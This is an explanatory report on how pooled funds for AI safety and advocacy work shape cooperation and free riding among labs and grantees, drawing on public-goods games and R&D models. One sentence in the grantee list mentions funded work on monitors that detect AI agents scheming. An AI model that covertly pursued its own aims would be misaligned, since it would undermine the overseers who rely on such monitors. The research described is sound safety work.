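# How shared funding pools affect cooperation and competition among AI labs and advocacy groups

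## What a shared funding pool is and which ones AI safety has

A shared funding pool collects money from several contributors and distributes it under one procedure. Such pools pay for some of the work in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents or misuse. In October 2023, for example, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined a handful of philanthropists in a fund of more than $10 million for outside research on the dangers of highly capable models. The four companies are rivals that sell similar products and hire from the same small set of researchers. The universities, non-profits and small firms that applied to the fund are also rivals, because they compete for the same grants. Such a fund may bring the rivals in each group closer together or give them one more thing to compete for.

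A contributor pays into the pool. It may be a government, a foundation, a private person or a lab, which here means a company that develops the most capable AI models. A recipient is a research, auditing or advocacy group that gets money from the pool; until then, it is an applicant. Advocacy groups are organisations that try to change AI policy or public opinion. The allocator decides who gets the money. It is usually a committee or a person, though some pools, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, use an algorithm for part of the job.

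Labs that fund research through a shared pool have a reason to discuss what is worth funding, and they may share the results. But each lab may also wait for the others to pay, or use the money it saves by sharing research costs to compete on building better models.

A fixed sum and a single deadline make recipients with the same aims compete, unless the allocator pays them to work together. A pool can also affect how much recipients depend on contributors. A group that tests a lab's models may soften its findings if the lab's money pays its salaries, but having a dozen contributors makes the group less dependent on any one of them. Because one pool can increase both cooperation and competition, anyone claiming that pools promote cooperation has to specify between whom. For example, a fund could get four labs to agree on a research agenda while making a hundred research groups compete for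 grants.

### Public goods, free riding and spillovers

Economists have a standard reason for funding some things jointly, which is that they are public goods: nobody can be excluded from using them, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Some safety research fits that description well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the four labs founded, reported in *Latest from the FMF* that the 2023 fund, named the AI Safety Fund, supported a test of whether AI models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. If a group publishes the method behind such a test, including how to write the questions, how to score the answers, and what score should worry a developer, every lab can read it, and one lab's use of it doesn't limit another's.

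In an invented example, the test costs $4 million to develop, and each of four labs would gain $2 million from having it. Together they would gain $8 million, so the test is worth developing. No lab will develop it alone, because it would spend $4 million to get $2 million back. If all four pay $1 million into a pool, each comes out $1 million ahead. But if one lab stays out while the other three split the cost, it gets the same published method for free and comes out $2 million ahead. Benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding. The three labs that pay still come out about $670,000 ahead each, which makes it more tempting to be the fourth. If all four stay out, nobody develops the test.

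A spillover is the benefit of one party's research to others who did not pay for it. If a single lab had paid the whole $4 million in the example, $6 million of the $8 million benefit would have been spillover. Spillovers can be partial or unintended. A paper may leave out the details but still reveal that an approach works, and a researcher who changes employers takes know-how along. The public also benefits if the test keeps a dangerous model off the market. Labs splitting the cost among themselves have little reason to count that benefit, but governments and foundations do have a reason to, which is one argument for having them contribute as well.

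Plenty of safety work is not a public good. Consider a filter that catches requests for help with a pathogen before the model answers. It runs on the lab's own systems and rivals cannot use it. The lab keeps most of the commercial benefit, in the form of fewer scandals and calmer customers, so it has grounds to pay for the filter without any pool. (Something spills over even here, since everyone is better off if the filter prevents an outbreak.)

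A research group's reputation is private in much the same way. Regulators and labs will contact the group that developed a respected test when they need another one, and that group will enter the next grant round with a stronger record. An equally capable rival gets neither benefit, even if it freely uses the published method.

Some products are only partly public goods. The developers of a test may keep its questions secret, because training on them would inflate a model's score. They can then refuse a lab access to the questions, so only the method and the published results remain public goods. A single safety grant therefore often pays for both something everyone can use and something only the winner keeps. The shared part gives contributors a reason to pool their money, while applicants compete for the private part.

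### Pools with money from labs

The Frontier Model Forum's founding announcement for the AI Safety Fund, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, lists eight contributors: the four labs, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor and a founder of Skype. The money was to go mainly to evaluations, which test what a model can do, and to red teaming, in which people probe a model for harmful capabilities. Earlier that year, the labs had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems, and the Forum counted the fund towards that promise.

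OpenAI's version of the announcement, *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), says in a footnote that Packard intended to pay but had not yet formally committed. It also says that more contributors might join. As of August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still gave the size as "$10 million+" and listed the same contributors, except that Schmidt Sciences, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, had replaced Schmidt himself. The announcements give only a total, so they don't show whether the four labs paid equal shares or one paid much more than the others.

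The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, administered the fund at first. A committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with experience in grantmaking advised it, so the labs had a say from the beginning but shared it with others. For the first round, in April 2024, Meridian invited the recipients instead of opening a competition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. It limited the money to research on models already deployed, which excluded systems that labs were still developing, and promised to make the results public. That promise makes the fund a plausible source of public goods in the strict sense.

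The fund then issued open calls in late 2024 for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). In June 2025, Meridian announced that it would close, and the Forum began to manage the fund directly. The second cohort of grantees followed that December. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, which received more than $5 million in total, an average of over $450,000 each. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect AI agents scheming, that is, covertly pursuing their own aims. The California Institute of Technology is working on detecting dangerous proteins, and Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

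The remaining money will go to narrowly scoped projects on urgent bottlenecks in safety and security research. The Forum does not say on the fund's page who now chooses the recipients. Who chooses matters more than it did under Meridian, because the Forum, which now runs the fund, is an association of the labs whose models the recipients study.

The second pool with lab money is larger, and a government runs it. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that studies the risks of advanced AI, opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, according to the institute's *How to apply*. The project funds alignment research, which studies how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. It began with over £15 million, and its launch partners included the institute's Canadian counterpart, two UK research funders, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.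 *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government body and several philanthropic and investment groups had joined by February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, nearly half of the £12 million added after the launch and about a fifth of the total.

*OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, in Business Today, quotes a statement from OpenAI that its money neither created a new selection process nor influenced the existing one. A separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers OpenAI's grant. The claim about selection is the company's own, but it fits the procedure that the institute describes. The institute's staff assessed every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. They then worked with shortlisted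 applicants on plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. Unlike in a sealed competition, these applicants had therefore dealt with the institute's staff before the final decision.

There is also an advisory board. The government listed its members in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Most are academics, and one is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Another, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that is among the first recipients. The institute says the reviewers and the moderation board made the selection, and its account describes no role for the advisory board in individual awards.

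Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The project can also offer recipients computing time, help from the institute's alignment researchers and investment from private funders. A small team may value the computing time as much as the cash, since experiments on large models cost more than most universities can afford.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the government both expected a second round to open that summer. But by August the institute said on its *The Alignment Project* page that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was "unlikely", though it expects to run other academic grant schemes. It gave no reason. The page lists over £27 million in first-round awards, the entire sum announced in February, so the money may have run out. If so, a second round would depend on the contributors putting in more.

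### Pools for advocacy and public-interest work

Foundations have also built pools, mostly for groups that work on rights, labour, democracy and accountability. Many of the people involved would not call their work AI safety, at least not in the Alignment Project's technical sense. This report includes these pools because they fund advocacy groups.

Humanity AI has the largest announced total, $500 million over five years. Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Packard and the Omidyar Network, announced it in October 2025. Much of the money would not be pooled. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, each foundation would make "aligned" grants from its own portfolio in one or more of five agreed areas: democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors,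 an organisation that manages money for donors, would also run a pooled fund with a small staff. Aligned grants coordinate the foundations loosely, but an applicant still has to persuade each one separately, whereas the pooled fund has a single procedure for applicants.

The pooled part is still small. In May 2026, the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reported $8 million in first awards and another $10 million reserved for an open call planned for that summer. Together these are less than 4% of the headline figure. Several recipients got $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which both press for stricter AI policy, and the Partnership on AI, a forum where companies and civil-society groups meet. Another $3 million went to a programme that will host community discussions in libraries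 about how people want AI used.

The European AI & Society Fund is older and steadier. It has pooled money from 20 foundations since 2020 and awarded €13.6 million to organisations in 27 countries, according to its *About Us* page. That is less than half of what the Alignment Project gave out in a single round. But the fund's income has grown. In 2026, it reported that 18 partners had pledged €10 million within 18 months (*18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*). One new partner, the Dutch lottery foundation Postcode Loterij, contributed €1 million.

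Every foundation that contributes to the European fund joins its steering committee, which helps set strategy, and can also join the working groups that select recipients. A small staff runs the fund day to day from within the Network of European Foundations, an association that hosts several such pools. Part of the attraction for a foundation new to the subject is that it learns the field alongside its peers while it gives. A recipient may find several of Europe's main funders of digital-rights work on one committee.

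The fund pays for advocacy, litigation and investigation. With its support, Civio, a Spanish organisation, won a case in the country's Supreme Court on the transparency of a government algorithm, and the European Disability Forum hired a full-time AI policy officer. According to *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*, the fund distributed €2.4 million in new money in 2025, partly through open calls, and also gave unrestricted grants, which recipients may spend on whatever their work requires. *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* announced two more years of funding for existing recipients, or about €64,000 a year for each group.

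The European AI & Society Fund is still making grants, and it began a new five-year strategy in January 2026. Its host, the Network of European Foundations, summed up the strategy as an effort to break technology corporations' hold over AI. The fund's latest programme, set out in its *Call for proposals*, offers €2 million in grants of up to €150,000 to groups that want to change how the public talks about data centres, jobs and young people's lives. First-stage applications were due by 31 August 2026.

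| Pool | Who pays | Who runs it or decides | Money | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Four labs, foundations, private donors | Meridian Institute until 2025, then the Frontier Model Forum | Over $10 million | Two rounds made; the rest reserved for narrow projects |
| Alignment Project | Governments, labs, foundations, investors | UK AI Security Institute, with outside reviewers | £27 million | Closed; similar round unlikely in 2026 |
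| Humanity AI (pooled part) | US foundations | Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages the money | Over $18 million announced | First grants in May; open call planned for summer |
| European AI & Society Fund | Mainly European and US foundations | Small staff, with contributors on the steering committee and in selection groups | €13.6 million awarded since 2020 | Active; €2 million call |

Among the four pools, AI labs contribute only to those that fund technical research. The foundation pools, which fund advocacy, list no lab among their contributors, and the European one was set up partly to oppose what such companies want. Labs and advocacy groups therefore seldom meet in the same pool. Labs meet each other as contributors while advocacy groups meet as applicants to foundations, so evidence about one setting may not apply to the other.

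Packard is the only contributor on both sides of this split, having given to both the AI Safety Fund and Humanity AI. Some donor funds outside these four also mix the two kinds of work. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, a private fund that Longview manages at its own discretion, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Its grants paid for research and engineering as well as advocacy on the regulation of advanced AI.

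Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI pay into both research pools, and Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla pay into both foundation pools. An applicant that is rejected by one pool and applies to the other of the same kind may be asking some of the same contributors again through a different allocator.

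## What makes labs pay into a pool or hold back

Most pools accept large and small payments alike, and economists study that kind of choice with a simple game. Suppose that four labs have $10 million each. A lab can keep its money or put some or all of it into a pool for safety research, and every dollar in the pool returns $0.40 in benefits to each lab, no matter who paid it. A dollar therefore produces $1.60 of benefit, but the lab that gave it up gets only $0.40 back. A lab that pays *c* million dollars ends up with this many million:

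(10 − *c*) + 0.4 × (everything in the pool)

The table works this out for one lab when each of the others pays either everything or nothing.

| Other labs that pay $10 million | This lab pays $10 million | This lab pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | $10 million |
| One | $8 million | $14 million |
| Two | $12 million | $18 million |
| Three | $16 million | $22 million |

If all four labs pay, each ends up with $16 million, and if none does, each keeps its $10 million. If only one lab holds back, it gets $22 million and the other three get $12 million each. In every row of the table, a lab ends up with $6 million more by paying nothing, so paying nothing is its best reply, the choice that leaves it best off given what the others do. The other labs face the same payoffs, so if each looks only at its own result, none pays and each ends up with $10 million instead of $16 million.

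A self-interested lab will pay only if something makes up the missing $0.60. A government or foundation could match contributions. If it added $1.50 to the pool for every dollar a lab put in, the lab's return on that dollar would rise to $1. Quadratic matching is one formula for setting the match. The lab might also get something for itself, such as influence over the research, good publicity or goodwill from a regulator.

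Repeating the game can also encourage labs to pay. Suppose the labs play every year, and each pays only if all the others paid the year before. A lab that holds back gains $6 million at once and loses $6 million in every later year, because the pool collapses. It should keep paying if it values next year's money at least half as much as this year's. But this works only if the labs can see who paid and nobody knows when the game will end. In a known final year no lab would have a reason to pay, so the threat of collapse would not deter labs from holding back the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

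Two labs can check on each other more easily than four can. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, so each could see what it got in return. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) presents this exchange as an example of what rival labs can do together. Contributors to the AI Safety Fund can't tell from the public announcements how much each of the others gave, because the announcements give only the total.

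### Larger contributors and outside money

In the game, each dollar achieves as much as the last, but in real research the first million dollars usually achieves more than the fiftieth million. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models competing labs and assumes that a lab that quadruples the share of its computing power used for safety learns only one and a half times as fast. With diminishing returns like these, a lab may gain from paying for the first part of the research itself and stop when the next dollar would return less than a dollar to it.

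Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the largest member of a group often has the most to gain from a public good, so it pays most of the cost, and smaller members benefit from what it has bought. He called this the exploitation of the great by the small. Say a safety test costs $4 million and is worth $6 million to the market leader but $1 million to each of three smaller labs. The leader will pay for the whole test, and the others will pay nothing.

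The public figures on AI pools are too incomplete to test Olson's claim. The government's announcement of new money for the Alignment Project gives OpenAI's amount but not Anthropic's or Microsoft's. Experiments offer some indirect evidence. *Cooperation across the inequality divide* (Suchon and Théroude, 2025) pooled data from 24 experiments in which 7,650 participants played versions of the contribution game. Players in groups with equal budgets gave 58% of their money on average. In unequal groups, the poorer players gave 55% and the richer ones 43%, and the gap widened as inequality grew, from under 4 percentage points to almost 20.

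This result suggests that a bigger budget alone won't make a lab pay in proportion to its size, but it doesn't refute Olson. A rich player who gives 43% of $20 still pays more than a poor one who gives 55% of $10. The rich players in these experiments also generally got the same return on each dollar in the pool as everyone else, whereas the large member in Olson's theory has more at stake.

Contributors may also respond to money from elsewhere. Peter Warr, and later Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986), showed that under certain conditions taxes and transfers among contributors leave total funding unchanged, a result economists call neutrality. For example, one lab might pay $6 million into a pool and another $4 million. The government then taxes each lab $1 million and puts the proceeds in the same pool. If each lab cares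 only about the total and the money it has left, it will cut its voluntary payment by $1 million. The pool still has $10 million, and neither lab is better or worse off.

Taxing the labs to fund the pool leaves its total unchanged only if both labs pay into it before and after the tax, and neither is taxed more than it was already giving. A tax of $7 million on the second lab, which gave only $4 million, would enlarge the pool because the lab can't cut its payment below zero. The labs must also know about the government's money and regard it as fully interchangeable with their own. If the money comes from taxpayers who never gave to the pool, the contributors cut back by less than the full amount, so the pool grows somewhat. Much of the government money in the Alignment Project presumably comes from such taxpayers.

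The economist James Andreoni objected that people also give because they enjoy giving, a motive he called warm glow. They don't get that enjoyment when the government gives instead, so government funding crowds out only part of their giving. Public credit could have a similar effect on companies, since a lab that wants to be listed as a contributor won't get that from a larger government grant.

In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) used the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002 to measure how much government grants crowd out private gifts. Most of these charities provided social services, housing, food or legal help. A $1,000 government grant reduced private gifts by $727. This drop is weaker support for the neutrality theory than its size suggests, because in their preferred estimate it came from charities cutting back on fundraising.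 The charities spent $137 less on fundraising and so raised $772 less, while donors responded to the grant itself by giving $45 more. In some other samples, donors' reactions to the grant accounted for up to 30% of the crowding out.

Researchers who win a large grant from a pool may likewise stop approaching labs for money, even if the labs would have paid. Andreoni and Payne suggest requiring charities to match part of a government grant with new private donations, and a pool could require the same of its recipients. But a research group with three possible corporate funders is in a very different position from a food bank with thousands of donors. The pool's own staff can also keep fundraising after early money arrives. The Alignment Project recruited OpenAI and Microsoft after governments and others had already supplied £15 million.

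### Whether pool payments replace a lab's own safety work

If a lab paid $5 million into a pool and cut its own safety team's budget by the same amount, the pool would move research out of the lab without adding any. Outside research could also lead a lab to spend more, because it would need staff to understand the findings and try them on its models. In the UK government's announcement, OpenAI research executive Mia Glaese said that the company's payment to the Alignment Project "complements our internal alignment work", but she gave no budget figures that would let anyone check this.

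A proper check would need each lab's yearly spending on safety staff, outside grants and computing power, from several years before it joined a pool to several years after. Similar figures from labs that didn't join would help show what would have happened anyway. A growing company can increase its spending on everything, so the share that goes to safety would be more informative than the amount.

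Even good accounts could make it look as though paying into a pool led a lab to hire more safety researchers, when the lab may have done both in the same year because it had become more worried about safety. Andreoni and Payne faced a similar problem, since a disaster can bring a charity both more grants and more gifts. They looked for influences on grants that did not otherwise affect donors. For labs, the equivalent might be a government that offers to match payments only from companies in its own country.

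Deciding what counts as safety spending is harder still. Gan (2026) explains in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that outsiders can measure computing power and a cloud provider can tell whether a job trains a model or serves customers. Telling safety research from work on more capable models is much harder, partly because one can advance the other. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one leading lab, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers, but that figure combines safety with the rest of the lab's research. In 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. A pledge like this would at least provide a baseline, if the lab also published what it had used.

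Several models from 2025 and 2026 address related questions, but none has rival labs deciding how much to pay towards research they all use. Gan's model of competing labs holds safety effort fixed and lets each lab choose how much computing power to put into capability. It includes a problem similar to free riding, because each of its three labs counts only its own share of the danger it creates. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), safety research advances at a constant rate that the companies can't change. Gan's separate model of computing power allows more safety research, but it has only one lab and a regulator, so the lab has no rival to free ride on.

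*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that choose how much to invest in safety. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. The supplier may invest too little because those firms and their customers keep part of the benefit. The same kind of spillover makes labs hold back from a pool, although there the benefit goes to rivals rather than to firms and customers further down the supply chain.

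*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers a compulsory alternative, in which policymakers require labs to insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. This would in effect force the labs into a joint venture on safety research. In the contribution game, such a requirement would bring every lab to $16 million. But an insurer has little reason to pay for speculative research with no bearing on its customers' existing products, so some of the most widely useful work might still go unfunded.

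### What people do in experiments

People in experiments give more to a shared pool than the theory of pure self-interest predicts. *Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993), a survey of these experiments, describes a typical one in which four students get $5 each and put as much as they like into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally, so each dollar returns $0.50 to the student who gave it. A purely selfish student would give nothing, but groups generally give between $8 and $12 of their $20, or 40% to 60%.

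Giving tends to fall when the same people play repeatedly. By the last round, about 70% of players typically give nothing. Suchon and Théroude describe the usual explanation that most people will give if others do, but a minority free ride and the rest gradually stop giving. In their data, the first round alone also showed no sign that the gap between richer and poorer players widened with inequality. For a pool that depends on renewals, the second and third payments are therefore better evidence of cooperation than the first.

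Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, combined 27 studies with 711 groups to find out what affects average contributions to a shared pool. People gave more when each dollar they contributed returned more to them, when they could talk and when their group stayed the same. They gave less when their budgets differed or when they had played before. AI labs can talk and keep meeting the same few rivals, but they also have unequal budgets and plenty of experience in looking after their own interests.

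Labs also differ in what they gain from a given piece of research. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, gave players different private returns and changed them after every decision. They saw much more free riding than in experiments where everyone had the same returns, but contributions declined very little over time. The usual contribution rate of 40% to 60% may therefore overstate what labs would contribute, because a project can matter far more to some labs than to others.

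Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested what happens when players can punish each other, in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). Their game resembles a small version of the labs' situation. Groups of four had 20 tokens each, and every token in the pool returned 0.4 to each player. After seeing what the others had given, a player could pay to cut someone's earnings by 10% or more. Players did punish each other, though a selfish player never would, since the punisher bears the cost and everyone shares the benefit. Contributions rose as a result. In groups that stayed together, average giving was about 38% of the tokens without punishment and 85% with it. Among players who met new partners every round, it rose from about 19% to 58%.

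A lab can publicly criticise a rival that doesn't pay into the pool, or stop paying itself, but it can't deduct a tenth of the rival's earnings. Stopping also hurts the labs that did pay. Governments have better tools, such as requiring companies that want public contracts to contribute. The participants in all these experiments also played for small sums of their own money, whereas a lab's managers answer to investors and may gain if a competitor falls behind.

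In a 2008 experiment, Manfred Milinski and colleagues added the risk of a shared disaster. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the game, each of six players started with €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it, depending on the version.

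An equal split costs each player €20 and leaves the other €20 safe. At the highest risk, players in a group where nobody gives keep only €4 on average, so meeting the target is clearly worth it, yet only about half the groups did. At the 10% risk, giving nothing leaves an average of €36, so failure is unsurprising. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* adds that most groups missed by a small margin, so they paid nearly the full amount and still risked losing the rest of their money.

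Other studies used the same kind of game. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication improved the results but did not sway the real free riders. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that poorer players bore a disproportionate share of the cost. These findings are hard to apply to AI mainly because nobody knows the target. Milinski's players knew they needed €120, whereas labs disagree about how much safety research is enough and how likely a disaster is without it.

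### Thresholds, refunds and a bonus for signing

Some safety projects have a known price. Suppose a shared testing facility costs $20 million and is worth $8 million to each of four labs. A lab that built it alone would lose $12 million, but if each lab pays $5 million, each comes out $3 million ahead. A lab may still hesitate, because if it pays and the others don't, the project could fail.

In 1989, Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman studied a rule that removes this risk by having the organiser return everyone's money unless the total reaches the cost. If three labs have pledged $5 million each, the fourth gains $3 million by pledging and nothing by refusing, so it pledges. Full funding is an equilibrium, meaning that no lab can do better by changing only its own choice. But if no lab has pledged, a single pledge of $5 million can't pay for the facility, so the organiser would return the money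 and the lab would gain nothing. No funding is therefore an equilibrium too.

Bagnoli and Lipman argued that the labs should still end up funding the project. They used a stricter definition of equilibrium, which roughly allows for a small chance that other players do something unexpected. If there is any chance that the others will pledge, a lab loses nothing by pledging and might gain $3 million. This argument is persuasive if a lab really has nothing to lose. But pledging may require negotiations, legal work and a budget that the lab can't use elsewhere for six months, and a small chance of success may not justify that.

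Refunds also don't determine how much each lab pays. If labs can pledge any amount, three of them might put in $7 million, $7 million and $6 million while the fourth puts in nothing. None of the three would gain by pulling out, because the facility would then go unfunded, and the fourth would get its $8 million benefit for free. Every lab therefore has a reason to wait to see whether the others will cover the cost.

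In 1998, Alexander Tabarrok proposed a fix called the dominant assurance contract. The organiser sets each lab's share in advance and promises that if the deal falls through, the labs that signed will get a bonus. For example, the share might be $5 million and the bonus $500,000, with the facility going ahead only if all four labs sign.

| What the other three labs do | This lab signs | This lab refuses |
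|---|---|---|
| All three sign | Gains $3 million | Gains nothing |
| At least one refuses | Gains $500,000 | Gains nothing |

Each lab is now better off signing whatever the others do, so leaving the pool unfunded is no longer an equilibrium. If all the labs reason this way, they all sign and the organiser never pays the bonus.

The arithmetic works only if the facility needs all four labs. If it could go ahead with three, a lab that expected the others to sign would refuse and get the $8 million benefit without paying. But needing all four also lets any one of them block the project. If one lab privately thinks the facility is worth only $4 million, it will refuse to pay $5 million, and the organiser will owe the other three $1.5 million. So somebody has to put money at risk and estimate fairly well what the project is worth to each lab. A foundation could do that for a single facility,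 but it would be harder for a broad research programme, where nobody can say beforehand what $20 million will produce.

The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project both announced their initial funding and left room for more contributors. That gets research started sooner, but a lab that stays out knows the work will proceed without it.

### Pool payments and the money labs control alone

Labs have promised far more money through their own organisations than through pools. The AI Safety Fund has a little over $10 million in total, and OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project was worth $7.5 million. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it said the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI risks. That is more than 3,000 times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, although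 the foundation's money is for a much wider range of work and may take many years to spend.

Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. 2 News' *Philanthropy Anthropic* (2026) gives a valuation of $965 billion for the company, which would make those shares worth about $48 billion. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and it may receive more shares if Anthropic's value rises. It could give to non-profits, pay groups of people directly or address AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic had not yet explained how it would govern the fund.

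These commitments show that labs will set aside very large sums for public purposes, at least on paper, which suggests that free riding isn't the whole explanation. But it could well explain part of the difference in what they fund. A lab might pay generously for health research and support for workers, and still wait for its competitors to fund safety research that rivals can use.

Control is another possible reason. Anthropic said that its fund would have more "flexibility and scale", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, and a company deciding alone does have more flexibility than one that must agree with its rivals. Political giving shows this most clearly. Anthropic gave money directly to Public First Action, an advocacy group, to draw attention to the debate over AI policy, and it supports tighter export controls on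 advanced chips. Competitors that disagree with those aims would hardly pay for them through a common fund. (The Public Benefit Fund itself won't do any lobbying or political giving.)

The pools fit less well with the explanation that labs mainly want control. The labs have had a say in the AI Safety Fund from the start, yet it has stayed small. OpenAI put a large sum into the Alignment Project while saying that it had no influence over who got the grants. Two pools are a very small sample, though, and the Alignment Project opened almost two years after the fund, when the labs had more money to give.

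Credit is another reason for a lab to run its own programme, which carries the lab's name and sometimes its product. Anthropic's $150 million Claude Corps, named after its AI model, will place 1,000 trained fellows in non-profits for a year to help them use AI. Fortune (2026) reports that at least 400 of the host organisations will get $10,000 each and free credits for using Claude. The grants come to at least $4 million, a small part of the total, and the non-profits will learn to work with Anthropic's product. This kind of private return could make up the missing $0.60 in the contribution game.

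Contributors to a pool also get public credit, but they share it. When a pool publishes its contributors' names but not the amounts, as the AI Safety Fund's announcement did, a lab can get most of the credit for a small payment. For the Alignment Project, the government published OpenAI's amount in a press release in which ministers thanked the company. Both cases are consistent with labs paying for recognition, but the labs might have paid without it.

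A lab may also hold back because it has valuable shares but little spare cash, as can happen at a fast-growing private company. It is easier to assign shares to the company's own fund than to a pool that has to pay grants soon.

The desire for control and credit explains the large single-company funds better than free riding does, but free riding is still a good explanation for why the pools are small. A pool could test for the credit motive by publishing each contributor's amount in one round and only the total in the next. If payments fell, credit was probably part of the reason for giving. It could test for the control motive by letting only some labs choose the research topic for their share, giving all of them the same publicity, and comparing what they pay.

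## Whether joint research funding slows or feeds the race between labs

Labs that pay into a shared pool still compete for customers, and the research it funds can change how they compete. If that research makes safety cheaper to achieve, a lab may make its models safer, or it may release its next model sooner. Economists have studied joint research between rivals since the 1980s, mostly in manufacturing. A much smaller literature models the race to build advanced AI.

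### When rivals do more research together than apart

Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin published the standard model in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). Two firms sell the same product. They first decide how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers a firm's cost of making each unit, and a fraction β of that saving spills over to the rival for free. Each firm therefore ends up with this unit cost:

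starting cost − own research − β × rival's research

The solution starts from the second stage. With the straight-line demand in the model, a $1 fall in a firm's own cost raises its output by two steps, and a $1 fall in its rival's cost lowers its output by one step, where a step is a fixed amount of output. If firm A does enough research to cut its own cost by $1, firm B gets a free saving of β dollars, which raises B's output by 2β steps, but A's lower cost reduces B's output by one step. B's output therefore changes by 2β − 1 steps, so B gains from A's research if β is above one half and loses if β is below it.

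Two firms that set their research budgets together to maximize their combined profit consider how each firm's research affects the other's profit, which a firm deciding alone ignores. They do more research together than they would separately when β, the fraction of each firm's research that spills over to the other, is above one half. They do less when β is below one half, because each firm's research then mostly takes sales from the other. The threshold is still one half with four firms, provided that the same fraction spills over to each of them.

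The table applies the model to an invented market. The most any customer would pay is $100 above the starting unit cost, each additional unit sold lowers the price by $1, and cutting the unit cost by *x* dollars takes 2*x*² dollars of research.

| Fraction that spills over (β) | Saving from each firm's own research, budgets set separately | Saving from each firm's own research, budgets set together |
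|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.50 | $5.88 |
| 0.2 | $11.36 | $7.25 |
| 0.5 | $9.52 | $9.52 |
| 0.8 | $7.58 | $12.20 |
| 1 | $6.25 | $14.29 |

A published method for testing whether an AI model can help someone make a pathogen belongs near the bottom of the table because every lab can copy it, and joint budgets there more than double the amount of research. A training technique that a lab can keep secret belongs near the top, where joint budgets would cut the amount of research by about half. On this model, a pool should pay for research that every lab can copy and leave the rest to the labs.

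Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang showed in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (1992) that firms that share all their results but set their research budgets separately make less technical progress than firms that don't cooperate at all. The same happens in the example above. At β = 0.2, each firm's cost falls by $13.64 without cooperation, including the savings from what it learns from its rival. If the firms share all their results without agreeing on budgets, the reduction shrinks to $12.50, because each relies on the other to do the research. If they also agree on budgets, the reduction grows to $28.57. The AI Safety Fund promises to publish its results, but its announcements don't commit the labs to a level of spending.

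The model fits AI safety only loosely. In the model, research makes a product cheaper, whereas some safety work makes a product more expensive or slower. It also leaves out the public, who would share in the benefit of an avoided disaster. Finally, its firms produce more when production gets cheaper. At full spillover, joint research raises each firm's output by 14% compared with separate research. That is good for customers in the market for memory chips, but if more output in AI means more powerful models sooner, it may be what safety research was meant to guard against.

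### What research consortia did in other industries

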